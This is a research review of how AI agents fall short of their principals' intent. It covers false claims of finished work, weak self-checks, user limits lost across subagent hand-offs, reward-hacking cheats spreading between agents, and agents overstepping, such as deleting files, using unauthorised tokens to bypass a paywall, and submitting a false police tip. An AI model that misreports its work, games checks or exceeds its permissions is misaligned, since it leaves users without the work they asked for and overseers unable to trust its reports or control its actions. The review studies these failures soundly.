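Training on these scores would favour silent skipping. Attempting the work would score better than silently skipping it only if the grader noticed the omission more than half the time. Even a grader that always noticed would give 5 points whether or not the agent admitted the omission, so admitting it would score higher only if the grader also penalised concealment. The evidence that longer training made versions of o3 more responsive to their grader fits this account, although that study did not test unfinished work.

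Smyth and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also suggest goal misgeneralisation, which would not require anyone to reward a false report. If the training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, it could learn to report that it has finished rather than to finish, and nobody would notice the difference until the model was given long or tedious work.

To correct the incentive, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. This is weak evidence against the method in general, because admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting to having stopped partway through a feasible task.

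### How much is innocent?

Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from personal experience with two models, often on unusually difficult jobs that ran without supervision. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a failure reflects the model's aims or its abilities, and does not attribute the pattern to deliberate sabotage. Some early stopping may have been a reasonable precaution, because Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, and running out could have lost the work in a badly designed harness.

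Lack of ability explains some underdelivery. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% on the marking scheme.

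In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six newer models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. A chart can contain everything the principal asked for and still not be good enough to publish, so a model can fall short without hiding anything.

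More resources don't always help either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In the November test, however, models often relied on their first attempt at a research task, which is harder to distinguish from stopping early.

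Agents can also misread evidence they have in front of them. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change, and then certified the proof. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

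Stopping early is still the most likely main reason that agents left files unread in OverclaimBench. The files fit in the context window, nearly all the models touched every file in some runs, and instructing the agents to use subagents raised coverage. It is less clear why the agents then claimed a full review. They may have learned to try to appear successful, or they may have learned that reviews usually end by saying that the reviewer read everything. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which would be unsurprising if the claim were mostly habit.

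Varying the chance of detection would help distinguish these explanations. An agent seeking apparent success should overclaim more when its grader is unlikely to notice, while one overclaiming out of habit should do so about as often whether or not anyone can check. Greenblatt's experience favours the first explanation, but nobody has run this test in OverclaimBench.

### Why agents' own checks often fail

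*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that having an agent check its work before it reports can leave it confident that failed work is finished. The paper examined all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed, out of 63 hard command-line tasks, in a harness called openJiuwen. Ten of the failed runs ended without a final report, and the other 35 each ended with a report stating that the agent had verified every requirement.

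In three of these, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test. In each case, the grader later failed the work on the point the agent had dismissed. An agent can also pass its own check without noticing any discrepancy. The grader's criteria are hidden, so the agent usually has to invent the check, and if it has misunderstood a requirement, it will probably build the same misunderstanding into the check.

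One task was to design a games console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. The agent had no copy of that image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the design's output with the model's. Its repairs removed more than 99% of the mismatch. It then compared frame 40 of the design with frame 60 of the model, found no difference and treated this as proof of a perfect match. It rechecked the same way for seven more turns. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

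The same model succeeded in a different harness, where it also had to invent its own test. It got the mismatch to zero by fixing the remaining defect rather than changing what it compared.

An example shows why repeating a check may add so little. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 tasks right, and its own check passes all 30 along with 56 of the 70 wrong ones. A pass raises the chance that the work is right only from 30% to 35%. If the agent runs the same check again, the same 86 tasks pass and the chance stays at 35%. A different check that catches half of the 56 errors and still passes the 30 correct tasks would raise it to 52%.

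So a reminder to check again may do little. openJiuwen reminds the agent to recheck every requirement before it finishes, and it sent this reminder in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks. In the matched runs that Li and colleagues read closely, the reminder never decided the outcome. They studied the final reports for only one pairing of model and harness, with one scored run per task, so 35 out of 45 is not a general rate.

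Some self-checks fail simply because the agent doesn't carry them out. Greenblatt's system let an agent exit only after it stated that it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes stated this when it hadn't. Having a second agent review the work helped considerably, but the reviewer often overrated the work because of the first agent's write-up. Models may also be biased towards their own work. In Epoch's November test, they preferred their own output to better work by people.

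### Checks on the end state

Even human reviewers may not do much better if they read only the conversation. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying. The failure rate for all 150 was 57.3%, so the ratings were essentially no help in telling whether the agent had succeeded.

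A model judge that was also given the customer's goal and the agent's tool use did better. In a separate sample where 40.2% of conversations had failed, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

Advani's results for model judges were worse. Advani measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would score 50%. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 65%, and a full description of the task did not help the best judge. The judges were misled by confident closing language, which is common in false successes. Bodhwani and colleagues had an easier problem in one respect, because the failures they studied included cases where the agent openly gave up.

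A simple statistical classifier that counts words and phrases did better, at about 83% on tasks it had not seen. A person who reviewed the most suspicious tenth of conversations would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ranking, and 13% using the best model judge's. But half of the conversations flagged by the classifier would be false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when it moved from airline to retail conversations. It can help reviewers decide which conversations to check first, but they still have to check the database.

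Models check reports better when they have both the records and a specific question. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full record of an agent's work and asked it to find any unfaithful claims in the agent's report. It found 59.7% of those the researchers had identified. A detector built with the same model, which splits the report into claims and compares each one with the record, found 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms.

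The evidence a principal needs depends on the task. They can confirm a refund by querying the database, or an update to a pull request by opening it. A file review may need a log of what the agent read, because the finished brief can look the same whether or not the agent read the files. A log would have shown that the agent that claimed to have read 240 proofs had opened only one, but it wouldn't show that an agent had opened a faulty proof and misread it. To detect that, the principal needs to have the proofs read again by someone who hasn't seen the first agent's conclusion, or plant a few errors and count how many the agent catches.

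## How an instruction changes as it passes between agents

An agent with a large task often divides it among other agents, called subagents. The agent that divides the task is the *orchestrator*, and it writes a new instruction for each subagent. A subagent usually doesn't see what the user wrote, so it receives only the parts of the user's request that the orchestrator repeats.

Suppose an office manager tells an orchestrator: "Find out who can deliver 500 chairs by 1 June, and draft an order with the cheapest. Don't contact Harlow's, because we're in a legal dispute with them." The work might go like this:

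1. The orchestrator restates the first part for a subagent as "get quotes for 500 office chairs, delivered by 1 June". The manager wants folding chairs for an event, but "office" seemed a safe guess.
2. It leaves out the dispute, because it will choose the supplier itself and can rule out Harlow's then.
3. The subagent does its part thoroughly and writes to every supplier on the company's list, including Harlow's.
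4. It summarises the replies as "Benton's is cheapest, at £38 a chair". It leaves out Benton's delivery charge, because the orchestrator asked for quotes on chairs.
5. The orchestrator drafts an order with Benton's.

Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the manager ends up with the wrong chairs, possibly at the wrong price, and a letter to the other side in a lawsuit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen this way even when every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

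The subagent's instruction omitted the manager's ban on contacting Harlow's. This is a specification loss for the subagent but an execution loss for the manager, who stated the ban clearly and could not have prevented the loss by writing a clearer request.

### A simple model of a chain

Darapaneni and colleagues treat each hand-off as a relationship with agency costs of its own, and suggest a formula for how the losses add up. If each hand-off loses a share e of the principal's intent, the share lost after k hand-offs is:

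**1 − (1 − e)ᵏ**

If e is 3%, 97% of the intent survives the first hand-off, 97% of that survives the second, and so on. The chain loses 14.1% of the intent after five hand-offs and 26.3% after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues assumed the 3% to illustrate the formula and did not measure it.

The formula assumes that each hand-off loses another 3% of what is left. But agents may all tend to drop the same things, such as the reasons behind a request. The first hand-off would then remove them and later ones would remove nothing more, so the total loss after ten hand-offs would still be 3%.

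It also assumes that nobody recovers what is lost. If a check against the original instruction restores half of each loss, the effective loss per hand-off is 1.5%, and ten hand-offs lose about 14%, roughly what five lose without the check. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that a signal fades in the same way along a chain of imperfect relays, but only if no new evidence enters on the way. The result therefore doesn't cover an agent that looks something up or rereads the original request.

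*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) tested the assumption that each hand-off carries its own independent risk, using 1,012 records of multi-agent runs. The records, collected by Cemri and colleagues (2025), are labelled to show whether the agents in each run got out of step. If the assumption holds, runs with more hand-offs should go wrong more often. They clearly did in one of the five systems. The trend in a second was too uncertain to provide much evidence, and in the other three the number of hand-offs barely varied.

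He estimates that about one hand-off in sixteen leads to a misunderstanding. At that rate, the chance of at least one misunderstanding in ten hand-offs would be about 47%. This includes even small misunderstandings, so it isn't comparable with the 26.3% of intent lost in the chain model. It is probably also too high, because a run that is going badly tends to add hand-offs.

Chains of ten are also rare in ordinary use. Among 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, He found that only 7.8% used a subagent. None of those subagents had subagents of their own, so no instruction was delegated more than one level down.

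### Do the user's limits survive?

In July 2026, a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to test whether limits survive delegation when nobody is trying to break them. Its benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. Each task combines work that the user wants with actions that need the user's approval. In one, the agents must check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment until the user approves, even though the tool for issuing payments is available throughout.

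The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to groups of equal peers, and to hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down to the agents that use the tools. These are the averages for five models:

| Arrangement | Tasks with a forbidden action (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4 | 85.1 |
| Eight peers | 0.6 | 85.7 |
| One level of supervisors, two workers | 2.7 | 93.9 |
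| Two levels, four workers | 11.7 | 98.1 |
| Three levels, eight workers | 19.8 | 98.6 |

Hierarchies finished more of the work but overstepped much more often. The number of agents can't explain the overstepping, because eight agents working as peers hardly ever overstepped. Xu and colleagues attribute it to how the request is restated, since a worker in a hierarchy acts on a supervisor's version of the request, while a single agent acts on the user's own words.

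The results support this explanation only in part. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the limit had reached the acting agent intact. In the three-level hierarchy, four of the five models took forbidden actions in an average of 24.5% of tasks, but the judge found the limit weakened or missing in fewer than 4%. In most violations, then, the acting agent had apparently received the limit and broke it anyway. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses that people found in a validation sample, which is far too few to explain the difference. Deeper hierarchies also make more tool calls, which gives agents more chances to overstep, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those extra calls from the effect of depth itself.

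The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fits the explanation better. In all-Sol hierarchies, the limit was weak or missing in 46.5% of tasks, but workers overstepped in only 1.0%. When Sol supervised workers running the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the limit was weak or missing about as often, but workers overstepped in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 9.4% in all-Nano hierarchies. This matters in practice because using a strong model to direct cheaper ones is an obvious way to save money.

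When limits were lost, more than 70% of the losses happened at the first hand-off, even in the deepest hierarchy. The chain model assumes equal loss at every step, so it describes this pattern poorly.

An agent can also pass on a requirement without presenting it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a reviewer that finds a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The hand-off mentions the approval, but only as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent notes that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

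The researchers ran 1,296 trials in which the reviewer had correctly found the problem, and varied only the hand-off. No agent took a forbidden action when the hand-off stated the finding directly, but 60.8% did when it left the problem for someone else to deal with. These rates partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers told the acting agents to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop them.

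When Sun and colleagues restored the full statement of the problem to a set of damaged hand-offs, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of trials to zero, so this kind of loss is recoverable. In a related test, adding a label with an instruction to stop cut the rate from 81.2% to zero, while stating which approval was missing only reduced it to 73.4%. A hand-off evidently needs to include both a fact and what follows from it.

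### Failures that never reach the orchestrator

Information can also disappear when a subagent reports back. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, gave four models questions that call for a web search, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. In one arrangement, a single agent did all the searching. In another, an orchestrator with no web access had to give each item to a subagent, which ran on the same model and returned only its final answer.

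The single agent and the orchestrator both averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training data ended. On later facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the orchestrator 66%. When the orchestrator was allowed to answer from memory, its accuracy on later facts was no better, at 64%.

Some of the errors began when the orchestrator restated the question for its subagent. One question was when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. GPT-5, the orchestrator, had no information about the novel and requested the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent returned 2015, the correct year for the song. Adding this kind of detail often helps when the orchestrator has information about the subject. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones.

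Other errors occurred when subagents didn't report failures to the orchestrator. When a website refused access, a single agent could see this and try another site. A subagent often returned an answer without mentioning the problem, and the orchestrator sometimes sent another subagent to the same site. On items where a page was blocked, single agents were right about 73% of the time and the delegating systems 54% or less. The comparison is rough, because the delegating systems met blocked pages more often and perhaps on harder items.

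Stojanovska and colleagues then told the subagents to report any page they couldn't open. On recent growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%, while the accuracy of another model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 73% to 64%. Either unreported failures were only a small part of the problem, or the orchestrators made poor use of the reports. An orchestrator may also reject a good answer. One subagent correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator overruled it with 2022, a date from its own memory.

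Delegation is sometimes worthwhile. In OverclaimBench, requiring subagents made reviews of hundreds of files more thorough. An agent has much less to gain from splitting up a question about five books, and the hand-offs can still go wrong.

### When one part of the task takes over

A subagent may receive its part of the task unchanged and then pursue it too far. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) call this *goal drift*, defined as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In their example, a verifier meant to pass only sound answers keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, so the team repeats itself without making progress. This can happen even if every agent knows the overall goal.

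Their remedy is a *steering agent*, which sees the overall goal and the messages between agents. It can add a note to a message or send the work back for another try. They tested it on a team of five agents with different roles, using seven sets of search questions, and scored the answers out of 100 for how closely they matched the correct ones.

| Supervision at every hand-off | Average score | Agent turns per task |
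|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained steering agent | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained steering agent | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The trained version had learned from the results of its own earlier interventions. The untrained one made the team slower and less accurate, much as an overzealous verifier would. A poor checker can therefore do more harm than no checker, so the chain model is optimistic in assuming that a check only restores what was lost. Shen and colleagues measured scores rather than drift, so we can't tell from the 5.3-point gain how often drift occurs.

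### How much is a specification problem?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the best-known classification of these failures. Cemri and colleagues developed it from 150 expert-annotated records, then used it to label their larger collection of 1,642 records from seven systems. It groups 14 types of failure under three headings. *System design issues* include agents violating their task or role and systems having no rule for when to stop. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it. *Task verification* covers missing or mistaken checks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that the three headings account for 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% of failures, respectively.

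Some accounts, including *LumiMAS* (2025), call the first heading "specification issues", but the classification doesn't show that badly written instructions cause the 44% of multi-agent failures grouped there. The type under that heading most directly about the task specification is "disobey task specification" (11.8% of failures), in which an agent ignores explicit instructions, so it is an execution loss. Other types under the heading include repeating steps and losing the conversation history. Unclear instructions are more likely to show up as "fail to ask for clarification" (6.8%), which comes under inter-agent misalignment.

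The shares also depend on how one counts. *Maat* (2026) omits frequencies for individual types because they differ between revisions of the classification. It counts runs instead of failures. By that measure the three categories are similarly common, with at least one system design issue in 58.1% of runs, a misalignment in 53.3% and a verification failure in 55.2%.

In most of the systems behind these figures, agents worked in a shared process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a separate classification of failures for agents that each keep their own context. It drops failure types such as step repetition and adds others, including distortion of a delegated task's scope, which is closer to what happened with the chairs.

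### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also lead each other to depart from their instructions when no information is missing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

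Agents running GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This differs from the loss of the ban on Harlow's because every agent had the rule in its own instructions and broke it after reading something extra. Restoring the original instruction, which worked so well for Sun and colleagues, would give these agents no new information. A cheat in a shared record can also influence everyone who reads it, whereas a lost detail affects the agents further down one chain. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

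Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy a teammate's cheat. One is that agents take acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Even without a teammate's example, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who had not read this. The other is that agents learn a method that works from the record. A reviewing agent rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Both explanations are probably partly right.

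A warning from an honest teammate helped much less when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat marked as accepted.

In one experiment, losing information in a hand-off helped because it made cheating less common. Vaid moved agents on to a second problem, where the record showed no earlier submissions. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, while the rate was 32% for those that had started without any record to read. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

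Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The 94% figure therefore describes what happens after a cheat is accepted, not how often real teams cheat.

### Passing on authority, responsibility and verification

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating involves dividing up a task, passing on authority and responsibility, setting clear boundaries and arranging for someone to verify the result. How strict these arrangements should be depends on the task. A mathematical proof is easy to check, so even an untrusted agent can work on it, whereas open-ended research needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, call for tighter control than drafting an email. Their framework is a proposal, but other researchers have tested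 parts of it.

Authority has been tested most directly. Several early designs would have each agent pass on no more authority than it received, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes as a shared intuition but not yet a settled consensus. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend the same limit. Xu and colleagues tested it by giving each supervisor a list of permissions that the supervisor could narrow but not widen before passing it on. This stopped every forbidden action, but the supervisors couldn't foresee what the workers would need and narrowed the permissions too far. The system blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the work required, and the completion rate fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

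Their alternative was a separate component that worked out the permissions from the user's original request and checked every tool call against them. It reduced forbidden actions in all six combinations of models, though some remained, and it blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls. The researchers automatically approved any action the component would have referred to the user, so a real user might have stopped some of the remaining violations. For now, this is the best evidence for going back to the original instruction instead of relying on each agent to pass it on correctly.

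Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI agents will do most things that don't trigger a safety rule, so if one agent slightly misreads a request, the next two may pass the error along without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is permitted but doubtful enough to query.

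Sun and colleagues tried a simpler measure, telling the acting agent to check for authorisation before it acted. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the hand-offs were as damaged as before. But the agent had been told what to look for, which is much easier than recognising an unexpected problem. None of these experiments tests whether outcomes would change if a particular agent, or the company behind it, were answerable for them.

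The evidence on verification is mixed. Shen and colleagues' steering agent helped only after training. Vaid's reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could copy them. Removing them might help more than adding a second reviewer, though Vaid did not test this.

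## How often users meet the gap, and what they notice

In most of the tests described so far, researchers knew what the agent should have done and could check what it did. Someone using an agent for real work often sees only the result and the agent's report, so studies of real use depend heavily on what users notice and mention.

### Complaints in coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects. Developers published 14,789 of the sessions themselves, using a tool that exports their conversations with an agent. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions that developers agreed to share.

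The researchers counted an *episode* of misalignment only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

An episode could receive more than one label, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%. "Editor" means the agent ran inside a code editor, and "terminal" means the developer gave it work from a command line.

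| What the agent did | All episodes (%) | Editor (%) | Terminal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

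The misreporting figure, 22.58% before rounding, is a share of episodes, not of sessions or tasks. That is about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. Typically, the agent said something worked and the developer replied that it didn't.

The model attributed 36.5% of episodes to an agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and 15.4% to an unclear or incomplete instruction. The accounting identity counts the first group as execution losses and the second as specification losses, so execution seems to cause more of the complaints. But the model could not determine the cause of another 26.9%, and its labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time. Developers may also complain more readily when an agent breaks a rule than when their own request left something out.

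In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet committed.

Only 9.3% of episodes reached a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers watching closely. They may well be right, but the 91.5% is partly a result of their method, because errors that agents corrected before anyone objected would not normally count as episodes.

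Terminal sessions had 0.051 episodes per user message, compared with 0.132 in editor sessions. Developers tend to work alongside an agent in an editor and to delegate larger jobs from a terminal, so the lower rate could mean that terminal agents made fewer errors or that developers watched them less closely. Damage caused by terminal agents was more likely to reach beyond the code, for example to a live website.

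Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less common per message, while broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of them. Both problems could still have become less common per message. For example, if episodes fell from 100 to 50 per thousand messages while misreporting rose from 20% to 30% of episodes, misreporting would have fallen from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

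### Judging transcripts without waiting for a complaint

Another group of researchers had a language model judge 8,600 coding transcripts, from SWE-chat and from their own work, against written criteria. A session could count even if the user never objected. *Overselling* meant giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the record supported. In one case, a faulty tool returned empty answers to all 16 questions an agent tried to ask its user. The agent made up answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

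The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. It also found that agents had seriously weakened a test or review without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. Behaviour counted as severe if it was blatant or had significant consequences. The 1.8% therefore can't be compared with the 22.58%, which is a share of complaints of any severity.

The judge probably missed some cases, because showing that an agent left something out requires checking the whole transcript. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from one user's sessions, perhaps because that user had written unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. The researchers warn against using their results to compare models, since each model worked on a different and non-random set of sessions. For example, a model that people trust with harder jobs has more opportunities to fail. The results also do not independently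 confirm those of Tang and colleagues, because both studies draw on SWE-chat.

### Failures reported on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked beyond coding logs to 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, though several of these communities also centred on coding. They wanted to study how agents behave when delegated a task, so they excluded cases in which an agent simply lacked the ability to solve a problem.

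From a sample of posts, the researchers developed MANDATE, a list of 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. They then used a language model to apply the list to every post, which identified 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures. The most common were continuing without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed plan (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%). Passing a check while missing its purpose accounted for 1.9%.

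The 4,367 posts are 2.7% of the total, but this share doesn't measure how often agents fail, because it counts posts rather than tasks and people are more likely to write about an experience that annoyed or surprised them. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a test sample, though 95% of the labels it gave were correct.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users to find out how many had experienced each kind of failure. They first asked for an example from memory. Only 36 participants described a specific failure that fitted the definition, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read five short scenarios, each illustrating one kind of failure, and said whether they had experienced it. For each of the 23 kinds, at least one participant said they had. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced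 it, although nobody in the survey had mentioned it unprompted.

How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to the share of survey participants who had experienced it. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Reddit is therefore useful for finding what can go wrong, but not for ranking failures by how common they are. The survey isn't precise either, since only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and they reported whether they had ever experienced it, not how often.

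### Serious failures may be harder to see

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The kinds they rated as more severe were generally those they considered harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Failures they considered hard to notice included bypassing a security control (rated 4.24 out of 5 for severity), taking a consequential action without asking, and misreporting what had been done. Asking for permission unnecessarily, which is easy to notice, scored 1.93 for severity.

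These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured how often users catch each failure. Familiarity may explain part of the pattern, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. A type of failure that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated as both severe and hard to notice. People also cannot report experiencing a failure they never noticed.

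If the pattern is real, though, a principal who judges agents by visible results could easily choose the wrong one. Suppose the principal notices 90% of minor failures and 20% of serious ones, and gives two agents 1,000 tasks each:

| Agent | Minor failures | Serious failures | Failures the principal notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 18 + 1 = 19 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 9 + 2 = 11 |

The principal would probably prefer B, even though it has twice as many serious failures. This is a version of the hidden-action problem, which also arose in AM-Bench when instructions left out a constraint.

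When participants described longer-term remedies for a failure, they most often said they would change their instructions (36% of remedies). They were more likely to inspect an agent's output by hand after it had misrepresented its work or gamed a check. One participant now reviews the code changes rather than trusting the agent's summary.

### Doing more than the principal asked

An agent can also complete the requested work but leave a gap by doing something extra that the principal didn't want. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, collected from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model labelled 43.4% of the reports *overeagerness* and 6.0% reward hacking. An essay of the same title describes overeager agents as overriding permissions or safeguards to complete a task.

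Users therefore seem to complain in public much more often about agents that do too much than about agents that cheat on a measure. But the essay treats overeagerness as a form of reward hacking, on the theory that training rewarded agents more for finishing a task than for respecting a safeguard. Under that definition, 6.0% would be far too low. The reports don't show whether that theory is right, because users see what an agent does but can't see what its training rewarded.

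The reports are also unverified and self-selected, and a model assigned the labels. Users notice a deleted folder much more easily than a gamed test. The 43.4% therefore describes these complaints, not the behaviour of agents in general. Almost as many reports, 43.1%, carry the catch-all label "other misalignment". The two studies with narrower categories give lower figures for agents that exceed the scope of a task. Tang and colleagues found this in 10.2% of episodes, and Mittal and colleagues in 7.5% of failures.

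Users can object to an action even when they asked for it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, use the term *delegation regret* for cases where a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5:

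| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them. One acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a review. In the accounting identity, that student's regret is a specification loss, because the agent followed the instruction and the instruction didn't mention a preview.

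The email also had the lowest success score, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about its quality. The schedule is a clearer example because its average success score was 4.30, yet eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder. The study was small and used a test email account, and Pochampally and colleagues cannot tell whether the students minded more that the email was irreversible or that another person would read it.

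Agents may also overstep when something blocks their way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes one such workaround, in which Claude requested a token that nobody had authorised and used it to query vote counts that normally require a fee.

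Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Few people would read that omission as permission to give the police false information, so the failure was mostly in execution rather than in the instructions.

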